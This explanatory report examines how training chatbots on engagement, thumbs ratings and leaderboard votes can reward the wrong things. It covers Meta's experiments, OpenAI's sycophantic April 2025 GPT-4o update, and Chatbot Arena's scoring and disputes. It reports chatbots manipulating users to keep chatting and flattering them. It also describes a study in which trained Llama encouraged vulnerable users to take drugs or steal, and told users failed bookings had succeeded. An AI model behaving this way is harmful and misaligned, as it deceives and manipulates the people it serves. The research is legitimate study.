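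Removing a bias from the reward model may not keep it out of the chatbot's replies. In one experiment, Meta deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the stored conversations, which contained emojis that the chatbot copied and gradually amplified.

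### Does engagement mean quality?

Measuring engagement is reasonable for a chatbot that people use for fun. Use is voluntary, so someone who keeps coming back for months probably gets something from it. Engagement data also covers users who never rate a reply. Training for engagement does not have to make a chatbot worse in other ways. According to a language-model judge, the share of replies that violated the character's instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 of Meta's model to 5.8% in V8, although annotators were also correcting such violations directly.

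There is also some evidence that companion chatbots help people. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which these chatbots relieved loneliness by making people feel heard. But the paper's own experiments show that people may keep talking without enjoying it. The researchers had a language model chat with six popular companion apps, including Chai and Character.ai, and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases, the app tried to delay the departure, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something it had yet to reveal.

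They then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger explained the increase, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. Chai's continuation label would count each extra message as a success, as would Meta's prediction of whether the user writes again within ten minutes. Google Assistant's longer conversations also included many more refusals. A retention test might catch the problem, but only if it ran long enough for annoyed users to leave.

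Some effects take longer than Meta's seven-day tests to appear. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

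Because the ratings changed steadily, the lead would have averaged about 10 points over the first five conversations (one working week), compared with 7.4 over the whole month. A one-week test would therefore have overstated the month's average lead by more than a third. The participants had agreed to keep chatting, so the decline might be faster or slower among people free to leave.

Attachment grew even as the appeal faded. People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional health was no better. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small average benefits or harms. Kirk and colleagues also compared each person's trends and found that 45% of participants came to like the chatbot more and miss it more, as one would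 expect if it was giving them something worthwhile. Another 23% missed it more while liking it less, and engagement figures would not distinguish them from the first group. Some people would fall into this second group by chance, but the relationship-seeking versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people.

Researchers find it much harder to establish whether heavy use itself does harm, because they can't easily make people use a chatbot heavily. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after the team adjusted for how lonely or sociable they were at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led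 some of them to use it more.

The trial did randomise the kind of chatbot. People assigned to an expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for text. For the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These results were more favourable to engagement as a measure of quality, since the design people used most was not obviously the most harmful. Average loneliness also fell slightly during the month, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change.

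A year-long study of Character.AI users found a similar link between use and wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those still heavily engaged at the end reported lower wellbeing. Most of the link ran through time spent with other people. Use one standard deviation higher went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.15 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives

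−0.17 × 0.15 = −0.026 standard deviations

which is a very small difference. The direction is also uncertain, because the team measured chatbot use and time with others in the same survey. The chatbot may have replaced friends, or people who had lost touch with friends may have turned to it. With 63% of the original participants missing, the size of the link is uncertain as well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should not make engagement the main objective for companions, and suggest designing them to support users' relationships with other people.

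The average effect can be small even when individual effects are large, if they run in opposite directions. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. Most of those interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought their relationship with an AI had been good for them. One woman took her medication more reliably with reminders from her companion, while a man whose companion helped him manage stress stopped both his medication and his therapy. An engagement metric would count both as satisfied users.

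## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the evidence that users rate flattery highly

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had started to flatter users and to encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

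OpenAI wrote in a short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with details of the training and testing.

### What the update changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The weight of each reward shapes the chatbot's behaviour. The company tests many small changes to this process separately, then combines them into one model. The April update included changes to the use of user feedback, to memory (information about the user that ChatGPT keeps between conversations) and to how recent the data was.

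Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that they may together have made the model sycophantic. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the existing rewards score a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, and two changes each raise the flattering reply's score by 0.6 points. The frank reply still leads by 0.4 points with either change alone, but with both the flattering reply leads by 0.2, so training makes flattery more likely.

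OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies and so "likely" amplified the shift, but it did not call the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings the sole cause. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The two accounts leave unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The first describes the ratings as a normal part of training, while the second describes the reward based on them as an addition in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly.

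Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was easy to overoptimise. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards will raise whichever is easiest to raise. His explanation remains a guess because OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights or the design of the reward. It fits Meta's experience, where rewards based on hearts had favoured farewells and those based on thumbs had favoured long answers.

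### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new model before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
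| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but they were not yet part of the release process.

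The A/B test was a weak safeguard because thumbs ratings were now a training target as well as a test result. Users' choices between two replies provided little independent evidence because, like the ratings, they reflect what the user likes at that moment.

Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and they were vague about it. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update that had good numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Lambert has some sympathy with the decision. He estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that AI researchers make their living by improving measurable scores.

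### Release and rollback

The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

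By then users were posting examples. The programmer Simon Willison picked out one from Reddit, in which someone had proposed a business selling "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the post's title, advised the user to invest $30,000.

OpenAI replaced the system prompt's instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. Willison at first suspected the old wording had caused the problem. OpenAI later said the wording was not the cause and the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback.

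### Do people rate flattery more highly?

OpenAI did not publish the results of its A/B test, so the evidence on whether people reward sycophancy comes from other studies. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had defended the writer. Each participant read a reply that either defended or criticised the writer. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

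In the third experiment reported in the 2025 preprint, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

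| Measure | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic source more, and they rated it higher even though it made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label weakened the effect on their judgement.

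The differences in quality ratings are modest but large enough to win an A/B test. In the live chat, the margin of error implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, a random user of the sycophantic version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other version about 59% of the time. To detect the difference of 0.46 points with 80% power, a developer would need

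2 × (2.80 × 1.4 / 0.46)² ≈ 145

ratings for each version. A company with ChatGPT's traffic could collect them almost immediately.

But Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so someone who preferred the sycophantic chatbot may simply have disliked being told that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

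Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a challenging one, which questioned the user's views. All three had the same instructions on tone. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to each chatbot, without labels, and chose the one they would most want to continue with. Even with a neutral alternative available, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, against the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice.

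### How much flattery is enough?

Ordinary chatbots are already agreeable, so a developer also needs to know whether making them more agreeable would raise ratings further. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested this with four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, an "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. They first ran each version through standard tests, then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

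In the table, accuracy is the share of factual questions that the model still answered correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. "Backs both sides" is the share of personal conflicts in which the model heard each party's account and told that party they were not at fault. The last two columns are differences from the ordinary version on a five-point scale, calculated from the published comparisons.

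| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Backs both sides | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | – | – |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

People rated the objective version clearly lower, but they rated the extra-sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary one for respect or satisfaction. With about 50 people per version, the margins of error are roughly 0.3 points, so a small benefit from extra sycophancy is possible but a large one is unlikely. The objective version may also have sounded colder, since the instructions changed tone as well as agreement. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

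These results suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from frank to agreeable and then levels off. If that also held for GPT-4o, the good A/B results in April may have come partly from the update's other changes. The kind of flattery probably matters too. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three components and finds that people view a chatbot more favourably when it shows excitement, but not when it is obsequious.

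A second experiment by Naveed and Fain tested whether the preferred versions were more useful. The 198 participants drafted two emails, got feedback from one of the versions and revised their drafts. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but there was no detectable difference in the quality of the final emails, as rated by a language model. For a simple task like this, frank feedback somewhat lowered users' approval of the chatbot without measurably improving their writing.

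### Agreement that users are right to reward

A user who is right should get a reply that says so, which means a preference for agreement is not always a preference for flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two in three datasets of human choices between replies. A language model first judged whether the user's claim was valid, then scored how much each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

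| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers (Anthropic's HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, users only weakly prefer agreeable replies. On Chatbot Arena, the two replies were equally agreeable in 51.8% of comparisons, and when they differed, visitors chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Much of this preference was reasonable, because visitors favoured agreement with valid claims.

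The exception is the +23.4 for website visitors whose moral or personal claims were invalid. These visitors were judging replies to their own messages, while the paid workers were only acting as users. This supports Schulman's concern about having the same person write the prompt and judge the response. But the collections also differ in their models and claims, and some of these categories may include little more than a hundred examples.

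Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback can teach models to flatter with particular mixtures of claims and raters, but does not generally do so. They recommend checking how often each kind of claim appears in preference data and rebalancing the data before training.

### Approval ratings in real conversations with Claude

Participants in an experiment know that someone is studying them, and researchers ask all of them for a rating. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead examined ratings that people chose to give Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to one of three outcomes:

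- *Reality distortion*, or false beliefs, for example when Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy.
- *Value judgement distortion*, or moral judgements that are not really the user's own, as when Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict.
- *Action distortion*, or actions that don't reflect the user's values, as when someone sends a message to a relative exactly as Claude wrote it.

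Claude classified the conversations so that researchers did not have to read them. Of about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Flattery accounts for only part of this risk, but sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs.

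The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely to get a thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it does not arise just because users give higher ratings when discussing relationships than when their code fails.

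Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that was not really theirs. But the classifier identified these cases partly from expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and a user who has just said something like that is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result shows that ratings can reflect harm the user has noticed. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and appeared to act on it, presumably because they still believed it.

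This is the most direct evidence on live ratings, but it doesn't show that users preferred the distorting replies, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. They may have been upset when they started the conversation and grateful for any sympathetic reply. Anthropic also notes that users who leave feedback may not be typical.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on to a chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and had a reward model pick the best. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Using it neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering replies by much, so it did not reproduce the bias in users' ratings or correct the problem.

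### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on users' ratings, which none of the studies above did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they used language models to play the users and rate the replies of a small version of Meta's Llama. They trained Llama to produce more of the highly rated replies and fewer of the poorly rated ones, then repeated the process with new conversations.

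The original model behaved well in almost all test situations, but within a few rounds of training it began earning high ratings in harmful ways. In conversations resembling therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded, because users gave bad news low ratings and could not see the error.

At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded this behaviour. In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% did, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement but gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

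Simple arithmetic explains why training would favour this. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 20% to 80% among the susceptible 2%, and lowers it from 20% to 0% among everyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would earn

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 0% = 1.6%

thumbs-up, far below the original 20%. One that encouraged only the susceptible users would earn

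0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.2%

In an A/B test, this chatbot would look like a slight improvement.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which do not include the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some situations, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped inventing bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which was a subtler form of harm.

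The experiment shows what training on ratings can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do, since the researchers wrote the instructions for how the simulated users rated. Williams and colleagues argue that the number matters little if 2% of users is enough. But real ratings are much rarer and noisier than simulated ones, which would make it harder for a model to distinguish a small group of susceptible users.

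### Why complaints revealed what ratings had missed

The reaction to the GPT-4o update is evidence against the idea that users simply want flattery. User feedback helped expose a problem it had partly caused. People noticed the unannounced change within days and objected, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" in its first account of the problem.

The complaints contained information that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do not. A person who posts a conversation shows exactly what the chatbot wrote and can explain what is wrong with it. Other people, whom the reply doesn't flatter, can then judge it for themselves. They are likely to find praise for a ridiculous business plan absurd, even though it may please the person who wrote the plan.

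The complaints do not show that most users disliked the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if only one in a thousand had objected, that would have been half a million people. The loudest critics may also have differed from the people in the A/B test. Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant for most conversations and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate.

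Longer use would not necessarily have lowered the ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot stayed ahead of the other two in helpfulness and in how much better people felt afterwards. Its users also felt increasingly understood, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions.

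Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral one, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7. The difference is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the sycophantic chatbot's users spent no less time with other people. But a developer who asked users only about the chatbot would have seen good results and missed this difference.

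Public complaints also do little to prevent harm that few people see. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that users shared examples as jokes. But a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained would give 98% of its users nothing to complain about, and the 2% it harmed would be the least likely to object.

### What has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had said it would change how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

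Relying less on user ratings does not remove the risk of flattery, because developers still have to decide what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a language model as the judge instead of people. They selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make the judge favour agreement. When the judge's instructions emphasised these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down.

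Sycophancy remains common in some kinds of conversation. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that sycophancy had declined with each generation of its models but had not disappeared. Willison quotes a later Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

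Other tests have found much higher figures. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time. A model that ignored the user's opinion would average about 50%. These tests forced the model to choose between two answers after the user had taken a side, whereas in many real conversations a chatbot has little to disagree with. The figures therefore can't be used to tell whether Claude is less sycophantic than GPT-5.4-mini.

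The rollback did not return users to a frank chatbot. Cheng and colleagues took the GPT-4o replies for their imagined disputes from a version released in November 2024, five months before the update. They also found that, across 11 models from several companies, chatbots sided with the writer in 51% of the disputes in which the Reddit forum had judged the writer in the wrong.

OpenAI's other remedy was to give users more control, including a choice of personalities. This would let people who dislike flattery avoid it, but in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment most people chose the sycophantic chatbot. Personalisation can also increase sycophancy without anyone choosing it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including an earlier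 conversation also raised the rate, even when it was with a different user, while including a long passage of unrelated analysis slightly lowered it.

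## Chatbot Arena: ranking chatbots by anonymous votes

Thumbs ratings and A/B tests usually compare versions of one company's chatbot, and the company decides what to publish. Chatbot Arena compares many companies' chatbots in public. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the website in April 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the procedure:

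1. A visitor writes any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side.
2. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models, then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad".
3. The site reveals the models' names. Votes cast after this point do not count towards the ranking.

Hiding the names keeps visitors from voting on reputation. The site also discards conversations that mention a model's name or its developer.

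The founders turned the project into a company, LMArena, in 2025 and renamed it Arena in January 2026. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes, which include votes on images, video and code. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's income comes from paid evaluations and had reached $100 million a year by June. The customers include AI developers, so Arena earns money from companies it also ranks. LMArena promised to stay neutral when the founders announced the company.

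### From votes to scores

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as developers do with reward models, but gives each chatbot a single score instead of scoring each reply. It uses the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If chatbot A leads chatbot B by D points, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The same formula turned round gives the lead for a known win rate P:

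D = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

A win rate of 70% corresponds to a rating lead of 400 × log10(0.7/0.3), or 147 points. A lead of 10 points gives a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or 51.4%.

Models ranked close together on the leaderboard are hard to tell apart. On 22 November 2026, Arena's (2026) text leaderboard ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. This 26-point difference means visitors would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time.

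### Confidence intervals and the choice of pairs

A rough formula shows how uncertain a score is. If a model wins about half of its n votes, the 95% margin of error for its win rate is 1.96 × 50/√n percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point is worth about 7 points on the rating scale, so the margin for the score is

7 × 1.96 × 50/√n = 686/√n points

This gives a margin of 21 points for 1,111 votes and 51 points for 179. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a ranking based on only 52,096 votes, shows similar margins of ±21 and ±47 for models with these numbers of votes. The model with 179 votes topped the list, but its interval was so wide that its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 19,000 votes per model.

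To reflect this uncertainty, Chiang and colleagues ranked each model by counting the models whose whole interval lay above its own and adding one, so models with overlapping intervals could share a rank.

The researchers also chose pairs of models to make the best use of each vote. The chance of showing a pair was proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval for its win rate. If votes on two pairs vary equally, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to appear as a pair with 400. In a simulation, choosing pairs at random required 54% more votes to estimate the win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. Votes on pairs that the site rarely shows count more toward the scores, so frequent pairs do not dominate.

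The site has since changed how it chooses pairs. In late 2025, LMArena gave new models five times the normal weight until they had 3,000 votes. Under the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models usually have an equal chance of being chosen, with adjustments for accuracy and "overall user experience".

### Crowd votes and expert votes

To check the quality of users' votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles, all of which included GPT-4 Turbo. The students didn't know which model had written which reply. They spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine.

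| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Win rate, visitors | Win rate, two experts | Visitors agree with experts | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% and 86.9% | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% and 89.4% | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues call the agreement between visitors and experts high, but much of it comes from GPT-4 Turbo being so much better than its opponents. Suppose a visitor chooses it 81.2% of the time and an expert 89.4% of the time, without either choice depending on the replies in a particular battle. They would still agree in

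0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75%

of battles, which is slightly more than the 72.8% observed. For the other three combinations, the expected figures are 73%, 67% and 71%, so the visitors beat them by 5 to 12 points. (The calculation ignores ties.) Visitors clearly identified the better model, but the study is weak evidence that they could identify the better reply in a single battle.

The experts also put the models further apart. GPT-4 Turbo led Llama 2 by 254 points in the visitors' votes and by 329 to 370 points in the experts'. The experts disagreed with each other mostly because the prompt had no single correct answer. Visitors generally agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Meta AI's users, who left hearts on answers they believed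 were correct, also had trouble noticing factual errors.

Some visitors also vote carelessly. In the original study, an automatic check caught 13 of 25 people who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts, and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary voters. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

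Visitors may choose a reply because it is longer or has a neater layout. Arena's *style control* estimates this effect and removes it from the scores. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the Bradley-Terry model can include extra features, which here are the differences between the two replies in each battle in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Because the same chatbot writes the longer reply in some battles and the shorter one in others, the calculation can separate the effect of length from the effect of the chatbot.

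Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B 60% of the time, a lead of 70 points. If A's replies are usually longer, and the extra length is estimated to account for 50 of those points, A's adjusted lead is 20 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

When Chatbot Arena introduced the adjustment in August 2024, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

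The adjustment can also discount real quality, since a longer reply may win because it contains more useful information. The effect of style depends on the task, too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the site stopped applying the adjustment by default to its ranking of search models, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the leaderboard. The version people could download was different. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version, which ranked about 32nd.

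By November 2026, the released version was 260th. Newer models account for much of that fall, but it also ranked below a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was 236th. So although visitors' votes for the experimental version accurately reflected their own tastes, they were a poor guide to the model Meta had released.

Under the current rules, a developer that wants a score for a model at launch, before its full public release, must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

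### Private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Developers could see how each version scored and then publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

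Publishing only the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high by chance. With 3,000 votes each, the scores have a margin of error of 12.5 points, or a standard error of 6.4. The highest of 27 such scores is on average about two standard errors too high, or 13 points. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the advantage is about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes come in.

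Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one part of the paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. For gains that large, the versions must differ in how much visitors like them, with a standard deviation of roughly 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and not based on the site's data.

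Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the site itself. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, a difference well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models fell between them. This 38-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce. Choosing between versions can therefore affect a developer's score, but two pairs are too few to show how much developers typically gain.

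LMArena considers it useful for developers to learn which version people like best, because the public then gets a better model. This is reasonable if visitors' preferences match those of the people who will use the model. If they don't, choosing the winner from many versions is a form of overoptimisation. Collecting new votes removes the luck from a score but doesn't correct this problem, because the votes still come from visitors with the same tastes.

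The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. Singh and colleagues do not reply directly to these points. Their finding that no academic laboratory used private testing is consistent with a policy that is open to everyone but mainly benefits companies with many models to test.

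Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on the number of privately tested versions and the publication of every score. The current policy includes neither, and developers can still withdraw an unreleased model during testing.

### Unequal access to data

Developers also receive data from the site, and Singh and colleagues found that a few companies received most of it. Based on how often each company's models appeared in battles, they estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

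LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. It also said that open models account for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' figure is 8.9%, and it covers only downloadable models whose developers also publish the training code or data. Adding the 29.7% for other downloadable models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

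To test whether data from Chatbot Arena gives developers an advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. A language model judges the answers on ArenaHard.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
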